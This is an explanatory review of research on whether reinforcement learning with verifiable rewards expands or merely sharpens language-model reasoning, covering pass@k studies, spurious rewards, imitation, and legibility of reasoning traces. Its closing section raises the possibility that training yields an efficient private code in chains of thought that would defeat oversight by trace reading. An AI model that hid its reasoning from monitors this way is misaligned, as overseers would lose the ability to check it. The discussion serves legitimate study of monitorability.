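In experiments with invented tasks, researchers knew everything a model had seen, but the models were small and the problems artificial. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training text of the public models that solve competition mathematics. They can still run a model from before and after reinforcement learning on the same problems, many times each, and compare which problems each version solves.

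### Where the base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RLVR, on six sets of problems ranging from grade-school word problems to the AIME. They gave these models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested models trained to write code and one trained on geometry problems with diagrams.

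The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model's success rate with 128 attempts per problem was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's.

In a separate run, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and followed its results on 821 others.

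| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy nearly tripled, but the final model solved about 43 fewer problems in 256 attempts than the base model. The base model could also solve most of the problems the final model could. In another comparison, a Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 consecutive coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed.

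Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR sharpens reasoning the base model already has rather than discovering new reasoning. To test whether the trained model's reasoning was new, they measured the per-token probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's traces. It was about as high as for the more typical of the base model's own traces. This test used only two problems, so it adds little to the evidence from the counts of solved problems.

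The loss of coverage is also less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, models trained for 150 steps with any of the six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried had slightly higher pass@256 than the base model (96.4% to 97.4%, compared with 96.2%). Coverage there fell below the base model's only with longer GRPO training.

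These runs also give a rough idea of how much better the trained models could be. The base model can solve about 69% of the olympiad problems within 256 attempts, but none of the trained models solved more than 28.3% with a single attempt. So even if reinforcement learning only sharpens what the base model can already do, it had done less than half of the sharpening available.

### Lucky answers and tight limits

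One objection is that pass@k counts any right answer, however the model got it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a version of this objection from Wen and colleagues, who point out that a base model can reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning. In that case, a high pass@k wouldn't show that the base model knew how to solve the problem.

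Yue and colleagues had anticipated this and read traces by hand. They chose problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts, where luck matters most. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 such problems had at least one sound trace, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. For the AIME, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems because the model could occasionally guess the answers without any working. Of the hard problems that remained, the base model had a sound trace for five out of six, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four out of six. The curves also crossed on coding problems, where lucky answers are hardly possible because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. Lucky answers therefore can't explain the whole result, though they probably inflate the base model's lead on some mathematics tests.

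One published trace, presented as correct, shows how hard this is to judge. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four items on a list. The base model gets a negative number, notes that there must be an error and starts again. It then reaches the equation 900 = 1924, tries a third approach and arrives at 73. So the base model checks its work and backtracks without any reinforcement learning. But 73 is the right answer, and the model reaches it only because two arithmetic errors in the last attempt cancel. It adds up the owners to 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905.

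Another reply, in a blog post by Setlur and Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University, is that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how the model is trained. They agree that it mostly sharpens when traces are limited to fewer than about 8,000 tokens, the training problems are narrow and the reward is 0 or 1. Under a tight limit, the easiest way to get more reward is to repeat whatever has already worked. With a higher limit, a model can chain skills it already has by proposing a solution, checking it, revising it and checking again. If the model is better at checking than at solving, traces with more rounds end in a right answer more often, so training makes traces longer. The base model can do each step but would rarely write such a long chain.

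The olympiad run fits their description of tight conditions, with 2,000 problems, a limit of 8,192 tokens, and 450 training steps, compared with 10,400 steps for R1-Zero. But more of the same training would probably not have helped, since coverage fell as the run went on. Setlur and Kumar's own example of discovery rewarded progress at intermediate steps as well as right answers. In that earlier work, a model trained this way solved many problems that its starting model had missed in 256 attempts, while a model trained on outcome rewards rarely did.

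### Training on problems already solved

A falling pass@256 might also be a side effect of how training divides its effort. Suqin Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from the fact that training sees only a few attempts per problem. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the natural estimate of the model's success rate is 1/8, and the estimate of pass@256 is

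$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1 - 1.4 \times 10^{-15}$$

More training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but it can barely increase coverage. Suqin Yuan and colleagues call such updates overtraining. Coverage can still grow on problems where all eight attempts fail, but the model learns nothing from those under ordinary GRPO. GRPO therefore trains the model directly only on problems it already seems to cover.

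A single success can be a fluke. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts has a pass@256 of only 23%, but the model will occasionally solve it in a group of eight attempts. To allow for this, Suqin Yuan and colleagues treated every success rate as equally likely beforehand and calculated how fast pass@256 would then rise with the success rate. The result was 8.73 for problems with no success in eight attempts, 0.27 for those with one and less than 0.01 for the rest, so the argument still holds in a slightly weaker form.

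To see the effect in practice, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the whole set. By the end, the model solved 64% of the training problems in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16%. These are its average results on two harder sets of test problems, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
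| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Over the first five epochs, accuracy rose by nearly 11 points and coverage fell by 4.5 points. Over the other fifteen, coverage fell by about as much again, while accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. Stopping after five epochs would have avoided about half of the coverage loss with almost the same accuracy.

Suqin Yuan and colleagues go further and argue that the model was learning to solve new problems all along, but that larger losses elsewhere hid these gains. Across three test sets, the base model never solved 265 of 976 problems in 256 attempts. After two epochs, the model solved 70 of these at least once. The paper's appendix explains that many of those successes could be luck. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed and the model solves it just once across the two tests, that success is equally likely to fall in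 either test, so the problem will look newly solved half of the time. Five successes that all fall in the second test are better evidence, because chance would produce that pattern only 3% of the time, but only 3 of the 70 problems had that many.

By the end of training, the model could solve 38 of the 265 problems, but again it solved only three of them five or more times. It could no longer solve 152 problems that the base model could, including 32 that the base model had solved at least five times. The losses are therefore well established, but there is much less evidence for the gains.

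An experiment gives their argument better support. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the two harder test sets. Wrong answers earned −1 in this run, so training could make the failed traces less likely even without correct ones to reinforce. A refined version of this method, which gives most weight to problems where every attempt failed, raised accuracy on all four test sets without lowering pass@256 on any of them. Coverage rose noticeably only on the 2025 AIME, from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems. The method preserved coverage, but three more problems in a single training run are weak evidence that it can increase coverage.

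### Which problems drop out

A model could lose the ability to solve a problem even if its training on that problem is never wrong, because updates on other problems change the same network. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) describes how this might happen to problems that the base model rarely solves. Most groups of attempts at such a problem contain no success, so updates on easier problems may remove the rare solution before training has reinforced it.

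The explanation is plausible, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports an average of 654 lost problems among the rarely solved ones and 201 overall, but the first figure can't be larger than the second. Counts from Suqin Yuan and colleagues offer some independent support for the explanation. Of the 152 problems their model lost, 120 were ones the base model had solved fewer than five times in 256 attempts. Chance alone would make some of these appear lost.

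Mathematics and code fill a good part of the text that base models learn from, so base models might have unusually good coverage there. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, therefore turned to tasks in which a model has to use tools over many steps, such as finding and buying a product in a simulated web shop. They compared 14 base models with the finished versions that the developers had released, on three sets of tasks with 128 attempts at each. The largest model from Google's Gemma 4 family, with 31 billion parameters, gave these results in the web shop:

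| Result over 128 attempts | Base model, share of tasks | Finished model, share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes succeeds | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never succeeds | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The finished model both succeeded and failed far more consistently than the base model. The base model overtook it after about three attempts per task. But for the smallest Gemma model, which has 4 billion parameters, the base version didn't catch up within 128 attempts.

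To compare many models, Oh and colleagues measure how much each one gains from further attempts. For every number of attempts below a limit $K$, they take the gap between the model's coverage at that point and its coverage at $K$, and add up the gaps. With $P_k$ for pass@k, the total is

$$(K-1)\,P_K - (P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_{K-1})$$

The "sharpening tax" is the base model's total minus the finished model's. A second version also adjusts for how much room each model had to improve on its first attempt. At 128 attempts, this adjusted tax was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and task set. A finished model can show a positive tax without having lower coverage, because a model that solved nearly every task at the first attempt would gain little from more attempts.

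The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. The developers haven't fully disclosed how they made the finished models, and the process normally includes imitation training. Oh and colleagues also gave the base models simple instructions and a more forgiving program for reading their tool commands, which raised their average pass@32 on one set of tasks from 15% to 49%. The finished models did worse with this help, so Oh and colleagues tested them without it. The result shows that finished models often fail at tasks their base models can do, but it doesn't show which stage of training is responsible.

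### Replacing one token in twenty-five

The number of problems a model solves can show that training changed it, but not how its traces changed. To find which changes matter, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, added them to a base model one at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested both the base and trained models on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

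In the main experiment, both models receive the same unfinished trace at every step and rank the possible next tokens. If both rank the same token first, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they disagree, the trained model's top-ranked token is added instead. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. The experiment used 120 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the recovered share is 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 86% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one from the Llama family.

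The first replacement always put "Alright" at the start of the mixed trace, because the trained model tends to begin with "Alright, I have this problem". Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to start with this word and then let it generate the rest without intervention.

| Method, 120 AIME problems | Pass@1 | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
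| The same, taking its own favourite token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's favourite token wherever they disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

One word can recover a third of the gain, but the exact share is uncertain. Starting with "Alright, I" recovered only 17%, and the base model's accuracy varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs. The opening word probably steers the base model towards text in which the writer works patiently through a problem. Zhang and colleagues report that the later replacements added another 5.2 percentage points, more than the opening did.

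In 38 successful traces on problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of these later replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and about 2% were words for opening or pausing, such as "Alright" and "Wait". Some of the pauses were well placed. In one trace, the trained model supplied "Wait" after a total of 809, and a check for double counting followed. Simple rules could not reproduce this. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at points where the trained model often did, accuracy fell to 4.5%.

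### What the replacements say about sharpening

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the base model would do as well if it favoured its most probable traces more strongly. They used power sampling, which draws a complete trace $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)^4$, where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability under the base model. A trace twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18–27% of the gain. On the AIME problems, it recovered essentially none. Its accuracy there was 10.9% when the paper's results are weighted by the number of problems, compared with 9.9% for ordinary sampling and 11.7% for always taking the most probable next token.

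Part of the failure was technical. The sampler only approximates its target distribution, and the share of AIME traces without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. More fundamentally, power sampling favours probable traces, whereas reinforcement learning favours correct ones. If a wrong trace is twice as probable as a correct one under the base model, power sampling makes it 16 times as probable. The best policy under a KL penalty, with the earlier $\beta$ of 0.2, instead makes the correct trace 74 times as probable as the wrong one. The test therefore rules out the idea that the trained model merely writes more of what was most probable under the base model, but not sharpening in the sense used here, which is making the base model's correct solutions more likely.

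Nor does the figure of 4% mean that the strategy hardly changed. Each replaced token becomes part of the text that the base model continues from, so an early choice can redirect everything after it. The mixed traces averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. At 4%, that is about 250 replacements per trace. Since the base model always preferred another token at these points, it would have chosen the trained model's token at most half of the time. If only 20 of the 250 choices really mattered, it would make all 20 on its own in at most one attempt in a million, as in the earlier example of 20 correct choices. (Other wordings might lead to the same solution, so this isn't the chance of solving the problem.)

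The base and trained models had nearly the same coverage, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the trained model 61.4%. The mixture solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is unlikely to be chance (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0 points), but its lead over the base model might be (95% interval −0.3 to 10.7). A mixture that instead chose one of the two models at random for each complete trace solved only 61.5% when Zhang and colleagues matched it to the same accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter pair showed the same pattern.

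So the trained model had learned useful choices that don't show up in its own coverage, and most of its accuracy is possible without the loss of variety. The trained model also doesn't make the best use of what it learned, since its choices led to more solutions when the base model wrote the rest. The mixture isn't a practical replacement because it has to run both models at every token.

### Gains from random rewards

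All these comparisons assume that the reward caused the gains from reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews an experiment that casts doubt on this assumption. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other experiments found gains even from rewarding wrong answers. The gains from random rewards hardly appeared in Llama or OLMo 2 models and largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

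If a coin toss decides each reward, an attempt's advantage doesn't depend on what the model wrote, so the updates should cancel on average. One explanation for the gain from random rewards is that GRPO limits how far a token's probability can move in one update, which might favour tokens that are already probable. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to solve problems by writing out code-like steps, which is consistent with this explanation. Others calculate that the effect is too small to explain the gain. They argue that a strong model makes few mistakes that a coin toss could reward, so random rewards do it little harm.

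Another possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. In *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of newly written problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Training with any reward might therefore help the model recall memorized answers.

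Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found signs of this. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with wrong rewards, the memorized answers became more predictable to it, while the full text of the problems and answers became less predictable. Llama-3.1-8B did not show this pattern. On LiveMathBench, which they used as a set free of leaked problems, accuracy improved only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model was learning the expected format there. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that leaving out the usual instruction to put the answer in a box can substantially shift the starting score of Qwen's mathematics models. Suqin Yuan and colleagues raised their base model's scores on every test just by accepting a correct boxed answer anywhere in the trace.

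Memorized answers can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards sometimes help on new problems. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using newly generated arithmetic problems and OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published copies from many points in its pretraining. Copies from early in pretraining barely improved, even when trained with correct rewards. Later copies improved with correct rewards but only a little with random ones. After pretraining moved on to selected, task-focused text, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy.

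To find out whether this depended on the model or on what it happened to write, Mao and colleagues took one copy of the model from just before the change of text and another from just after it. They then trained both on the same stored traces with the same random rewards.

| Source of the traces | Copy in training | Accuracy before | Average gain over 16 runs | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
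| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later copy of the model gained more from the same text and the same random rewards, so the difference must come from what it had already learned. The best runs show very large gains, but picking the best of 16 runs by accuracy uses the right answers, which the random rewards ignore. The average gains are modest, and they are a fairer measure of what random rewards do.

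In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In one of 32 runs, the model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The model had neither a problem to solve nor a meaningful reward, so any skill it showed afterwards must already have been latent. Researchers who credit the reward with a new skill therefore need a comparison run with random rewards, ideally on problems written after the model's training.

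## Comparing learned reasoning with human reasoning and its imitation

A skill that was latent in a base model must have come from its training text, most of which people wrote. Nobody taught the model to check its work during reinforcement learning, but the training text already contained examples of people checking theirs. Textbook solutions rarely include failed attempts, but base models are also trained on homework forums and programmers' discussions, which are full of doubts and corrections.

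The effect of imitation therefore depends on what the model copies. In Wei and Kim's maze, copying the shortest paths didn't teach a model to back out of dead ends, but copying traces that included retreats did. AlphaGo Zero used no human examples, whereas R1-Zero went without them only in its last stage of training.

### Making R1-Zero's reasoning more human

DeepSeek then built a more human-sounding model, DeepSeek-R1, because R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, the team collected thousands of problems, sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept the readable ones with right answers. Annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, then a language model rewrote more in the same style and people checked the results. The team trained DeepSeek-V3-Base to imitate these examples before a new round of reinforcement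 learning.

Much of this "human-style" data was therefore reworded reasoning from R1-Zero. The team preferred traces that start by working out what the problem means, include reflection and verification, and use the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I". The team chose this style mainly for commercial reasons, since users find such text more engaging. The team acknowledges that users may also trust it more than they should, and that R1's vivid reasoning style mostly reflects the team's design choices.

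Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) also warn in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that R1's human-like patterns may come in large part from selected and corrected training data, so they don't show that the model rediscovered human reasoning by itself. R1-Zero is the better model for studying what reward alone produces.

DeepSeek's results at each stage give a rough idea of how much the human style reduced accuracy. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on two mathematics competitions (the AIME and China's CNMO), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and coding problems (LiveCodeBench).

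| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| Base model after imitating the rewritten traces | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
| Final DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The base model scored 15.6% on the AIME at the start of R1-Zero's training, so imitating a few thousand traces produced most of R1-Zero's gain without any reward. But R1-Zero had to find those solutions first. Reinforcement learning then closed much of the remaining gap.

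The final R1 beats R1-Zero on the AIME by 1.9 points, or about half a problem out of 30. It is much better at coding but clearly worse on the Chinese olympiad and somewhat worse on the science questions. The human style may have reduced accuracy on those two tests, but R1 was also trained to imitate about 800,000 further examples, including writing and general questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of style.

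### A reward for staying in one language

To stop R1 from switching languages, the team added a reward equal to the share of a trace's words that are in the target language. Suppose all 16 attempts at a question are correct, but four of them have a fifth of their words in the wrong language. With a reward for correctness alone, the model would learn nothing from this question. With the language reward, twelve attempts score 2.0 and four score 1.8 (leaving out the reward for format). GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the twelve get an advantage of +0.58 and the four get −1.73, the same as if correctness alone were rewarded and the four were wrong. On questions the model has mastered, training therefore discourages a little language mixing as strongly as a mistake.

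The team tested this reward on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters rather than on R1 itself. The model increasingly mixed languages during training without the reward, but kept to one language with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly.

The small loss in coding is only weak evidence that mixing languages helps a model reason. It appeared on one of two tests, and adding any second goal to a reward can draw training away from accuracy. DeepSeek suggests more simply that the model mixes languages because its base model was trained mostly on Chinese and English text.

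### Which paths each method adds and removes

In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) counted how many different solutions a model produces after imitation and after reinforcement learning, because accuracy can't show whether the two methods change its reasoning in the same way. They sampled 256 traces per problem from each model and compared every pair by the short character sequences they share. They then grouped similar traces and counted each group as one path. The table gives the average number of paths per problem for models with 1.5 billion parameters.

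| Model | AIME 2024, correct paths | AIME 2024, wrong paths | AIME 2025, correct paths | AIME 2025, wrong paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.4 | 88.2 | 4.4 | 97.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3.3 | 46.1 | 2.3 | 41.1 |
| Imitation only | 22.2 | 82.2 | 14.4 | 67.2 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 22.6 | 7.0 | 16.5 |

Matsutani and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning removes wrong paths and imitation adds correct ones, which would explain why developers often use imitation first and then reinforcement learning. They found the same pattern in larger models and on coding problems.

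Part of this pattern follows from accuracy alone. A model that fails less often has fewer wrong traces to group, so it will usually show fewer wrong paths even if its failures are as varied as before. A model that succeeds more often will usually show more correct paths. The fall in correct paths after reinforcement learning is therefore more informative, because the model got more attempts right. It fits the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues measured. The one exception in the table is AIME 2024, where reinforcement learning after imitation left the number of correct paths about the same.

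The imitation models had copied traces from DeepSeek-R1, which had itself learned through reinforcement learning. So the extra correct paths show what a model can gain by copying a stronger reasoning model, but not whether copying human textbook solutions would have the same effect. The measure also depends on wording, so two traces that use the same method in different words can count as separate paths.

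To study individual steps, Matsutani and colleagues sorted the sentences from all four models into 2,000 groups by meaning. They drew an arrow from one group to another whenever a sentence in the first directly preceded a sentence in the second. In this map, the number of visits to a group declines roughly exponentially from the most visited group to the least. Reinforcement learning made this decline about 2.5 times as steep, and imitation made it about a third as steep. For example, if the base model's visits halved every 20 places down the ranking, they would halve every 8 places after reinforcement learning and every 60 after imitation.

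Reinforcement learning thus concentrated the model's reasoning on a few kinds of step, while imitation spread it over many. But both methods added loops to the map, where a trace returns to a kind of step it has already taken. We therefore can't tell from such loops which method a model was trained with.

### Backtracking on physics problems

In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to backtrack by copying R1. Both copies trained on the same set of physics problems, one with reinforcement learning and the other by imitating correct traces from a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers then counted backtracking in 100 attempts at each of 80 new problems by searching for phrases such as "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake".

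| Model | Accuracy | Backtracks per trace | In correct traces | In wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.4% | 24.2 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 54.1% | 23.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 |
| After imitation | 58.4% | 14.4 | 10.4 | 19.9 |

Reinforcement learning hardly changed how much the model backtracked, but more of the backtracking occurred in traces that ended in a right answer. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the model had shifted its backtracking towards problems it could solve.

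The change in behaviour may be smaller than it looks. The trained model solves some problems that the starting model usually failed, and the starting model backtracked a lot in its failures. Suppose training turned 14.7% of all attempts from wrong to right, and the model backtracked in those attempts as often as it used to in an average failure. Average backtracking in correct traces would then rise from 12.9 to 17.9 with no change in the model's habits, and this would account for about two thirds of the actual rise. Comparing correct traces on the same problem before and after training would show how much of the rise came from a change in behaviour.

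The drop in backtracking after imitation is harder to explain away, because the model backtracked less in both correct and wrong traces even though its traces became 17% longer. Woodward and colleagues suggest that the model copied its teacher's wordiness. It may also have copied ways of correcting itself that the list of phrases did not include.

The imitation model backtracked less than the model trained by reward, but still did slightly better on problems like those it had trained on. The model trained by reward did better on problems adapted from textbooks and research papers.

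| Test | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and course problems | 8.8% | 14.4% | 10.1% |
| Problems from research papers | 19.1% | 25.0% | 19.5% |
| TPBench (theoretical physics) | 25.7% | 31.4% | 29.0% |

Reinforcement learning therefore carried over better to other problems, but the study can't show that backtracking was the reason. On the problems where each model had improved most, the clearest change under both methods was that the remaining wrong answers contained fewer factual errors, such as misremembered physics.

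The choice of teacher also mattered. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the weakest of three teachers on these problems, yet copying it gave the best result, 58.4%. Copying gpt-oss-120B, whose short traces contained little backtracking, gave 50.4%, and copying the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gave 47.3%. Woodward and colleagues suspect that a small model learns best from traces that resemble its own. If so, polished human solutions might be poor examples for such a model even if every step is correct.

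### Human stages of problem solving

All these traces came from models. To describe how people reason, researchers need a record of people working, because a finished solution doesn't show a researcher or a model all the reasoning behind it. The mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld analysed hundreds of hours of video in which students and mathematicians thought aloud while solving problems. He divided their work into stages such as analysing, exploring and verifying, and concluded that success depends on both how much people know and how they manage that knowledge.

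*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied seven of Schoenfeld's stages, plus one for stating the answer, to 15 models' work on 100 olympiad-level problems. GPT-5 labelled each of 410,991 sentences with one of the eight stages, and it agreed with human annotators on 86% of 7,067 test sentences. The table gives the share of each model's text in five of the stages.

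| Model | Analyse | Implement | Explore | Verify | Monitor | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.8% | 36.4% | 9.2% | 10.2% | 1.5% | 9,250 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26.9% | 34.4% | 13.2% | 11.4% | 1.8% | 9,897 |
| Qwen-3-32B, reasoning mode | 25.6% | 36.9% | 11.6% | 10.5% | 1.8% | 12,931 |
| Qwen-3-32B, ordinary mode | 13.0% | 65.8% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 2,649 |

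"Implement" means carrying out a chosen approach, "explore" means trying out possibilities, and "monitor" means commenting on progress or confusion. In its ordinary mode, Qwen-3-32B spends about two thirds of its text implementing and almost none exploring. In reasoning mode, it spends about 1,500 tokens per problem exploring, up from about 26. Reasoning models also tend to work in a sensible order, analysing early, calculating in the middle and checking more towards the end.

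The distilled model's mix of reasoning stages is close to R1's, although it has far fewer parameters and learned to reason this way by copying R1. We therefore can't conclude from a humanlike mix of stages that a model learned its strategy from reward.

Li and colleagues also tested which reasoning patterns were associated with correct answers, using 500 traces from five reasoning models. Traces with a larger share of exploring were more often wrong. Moving from exploring to monitoring or fresh analysis was associated with correct answers, while moving straight from exploring to verifying or answering was associated with incorrect ones. This resembles Schoenfeld's point about managing what one knows. But harder problems probably cause both more exploring and more mistakes, and the analysis did not adjust for difficulty, so it can't show that a model would do better if it explored less.

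The study also does not show that models divide their effort as people do, because it did not measure any human solvers. It sorted every sentence into one of eight categories, almost all designed for human problem solving, so even a sentence with no human counterpart would get a human label.

Marjanović and colleagues compared R1's traces with published accounts of how people solve problems. People often try a quick guess or a familiar method first, then plan, act and check whether the plan is working. R1 rarely starts with a guess. It plans while it works, reaches a first answer, and then reconsiders that answer repeatedly.

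In one trace, R1 had to count the ways to seat eight people round a table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together. It treated the three as a block and correctly got $5! \times 3! = 720$. Then it fixed Pierre's seat and put the other two on either side of him, which gives $2 \times 5! = 240$. That count leaves out the cases where Pierre sits at either end of the block. R1 identified the conflict but not its cause. It still got 240 in its 13th round of reconsidering, and it got 480 in its 20th.

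Although a person might also get stuck between two methods, R1 repeatedly returned to ideas it had already examined and expressed confidence in. Marjanović and colleagues therefore doubt that its expressions of confidence reflect real monitoring of its progress. They found that R1 also resembled human readers only in part. It wrote longer traces about sentences that people find hard to parse, but it also wrote long, looping traces about the simple sentences used for comparison.

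### Mixed languages, odd words and shorthand

Some traces hardly resemble human writing. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In some tests, it used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as the word appears on ordinary web pages. Later OpenAI models have also mixed scripts. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in their sentences, but they were more common when the model was stuck in a repetitive loop.

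Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, measured how readable the traces of 14 models were. R1, R1-Zero and another open model, QwQ, often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters, then gave a clear final answer. The traces of Anthropic's Claude models were easier to follow. Traces became less legible on harder questions, and larger models tended to write less legible traces than smaller ones trained the same way.

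When Jose cut the traces off at a legibility threshold and made the models answer from the legible part, accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that the models needed the reasoning after the cut. But that reasoning may have included readable parts too, so the drop can't show that the strange words themselves carried information.

The results for R1 also depended heavily on which company ran the model. R1's parameters are public, and many companies host it. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated Jose's test with R1 hosted by a different company. Both runs used the same 100 science questions with three attempts at each, and GPT-4o scored how illegible the traces were.

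| Company running R1 | Average illegibility | Traces scoring 5 or more | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's test) | 4.3 | 34.9% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita (repeat) | 2.3 | 0.5% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

(The remaining answers were partly correct.) The repeat produced no gibberish and fewer wrong answers. On the questions with the worst traces in Jose's test, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. The most likely explanation is that something was wrong with how the first company ran the model. In an earlier comment quoted in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Jose noted that a low sampling temperature also reduces illegible text.

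Jose found the repeat convincing and agreed that some of the paper's claims lack good evidence. But Jose pointed out that illegible text could still help a model more than stopping early would, even if readable text would help more. A further test, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, had found very little overall relation between legibility and correctness, although on many individual questions legible traces did noticeably better or worse. So the case that R1 needs illegible text is now weak, but the repeat did not test whether the other models need it.

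### Why traces become strange

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) sorts the possible explanations into types. For anyone who wants to supervise a model by reading its traces, the most worrying explanation is that training creates an efficient private code. Developers often penalize long traces, which rewards a model for putting more information into fewer tokens.

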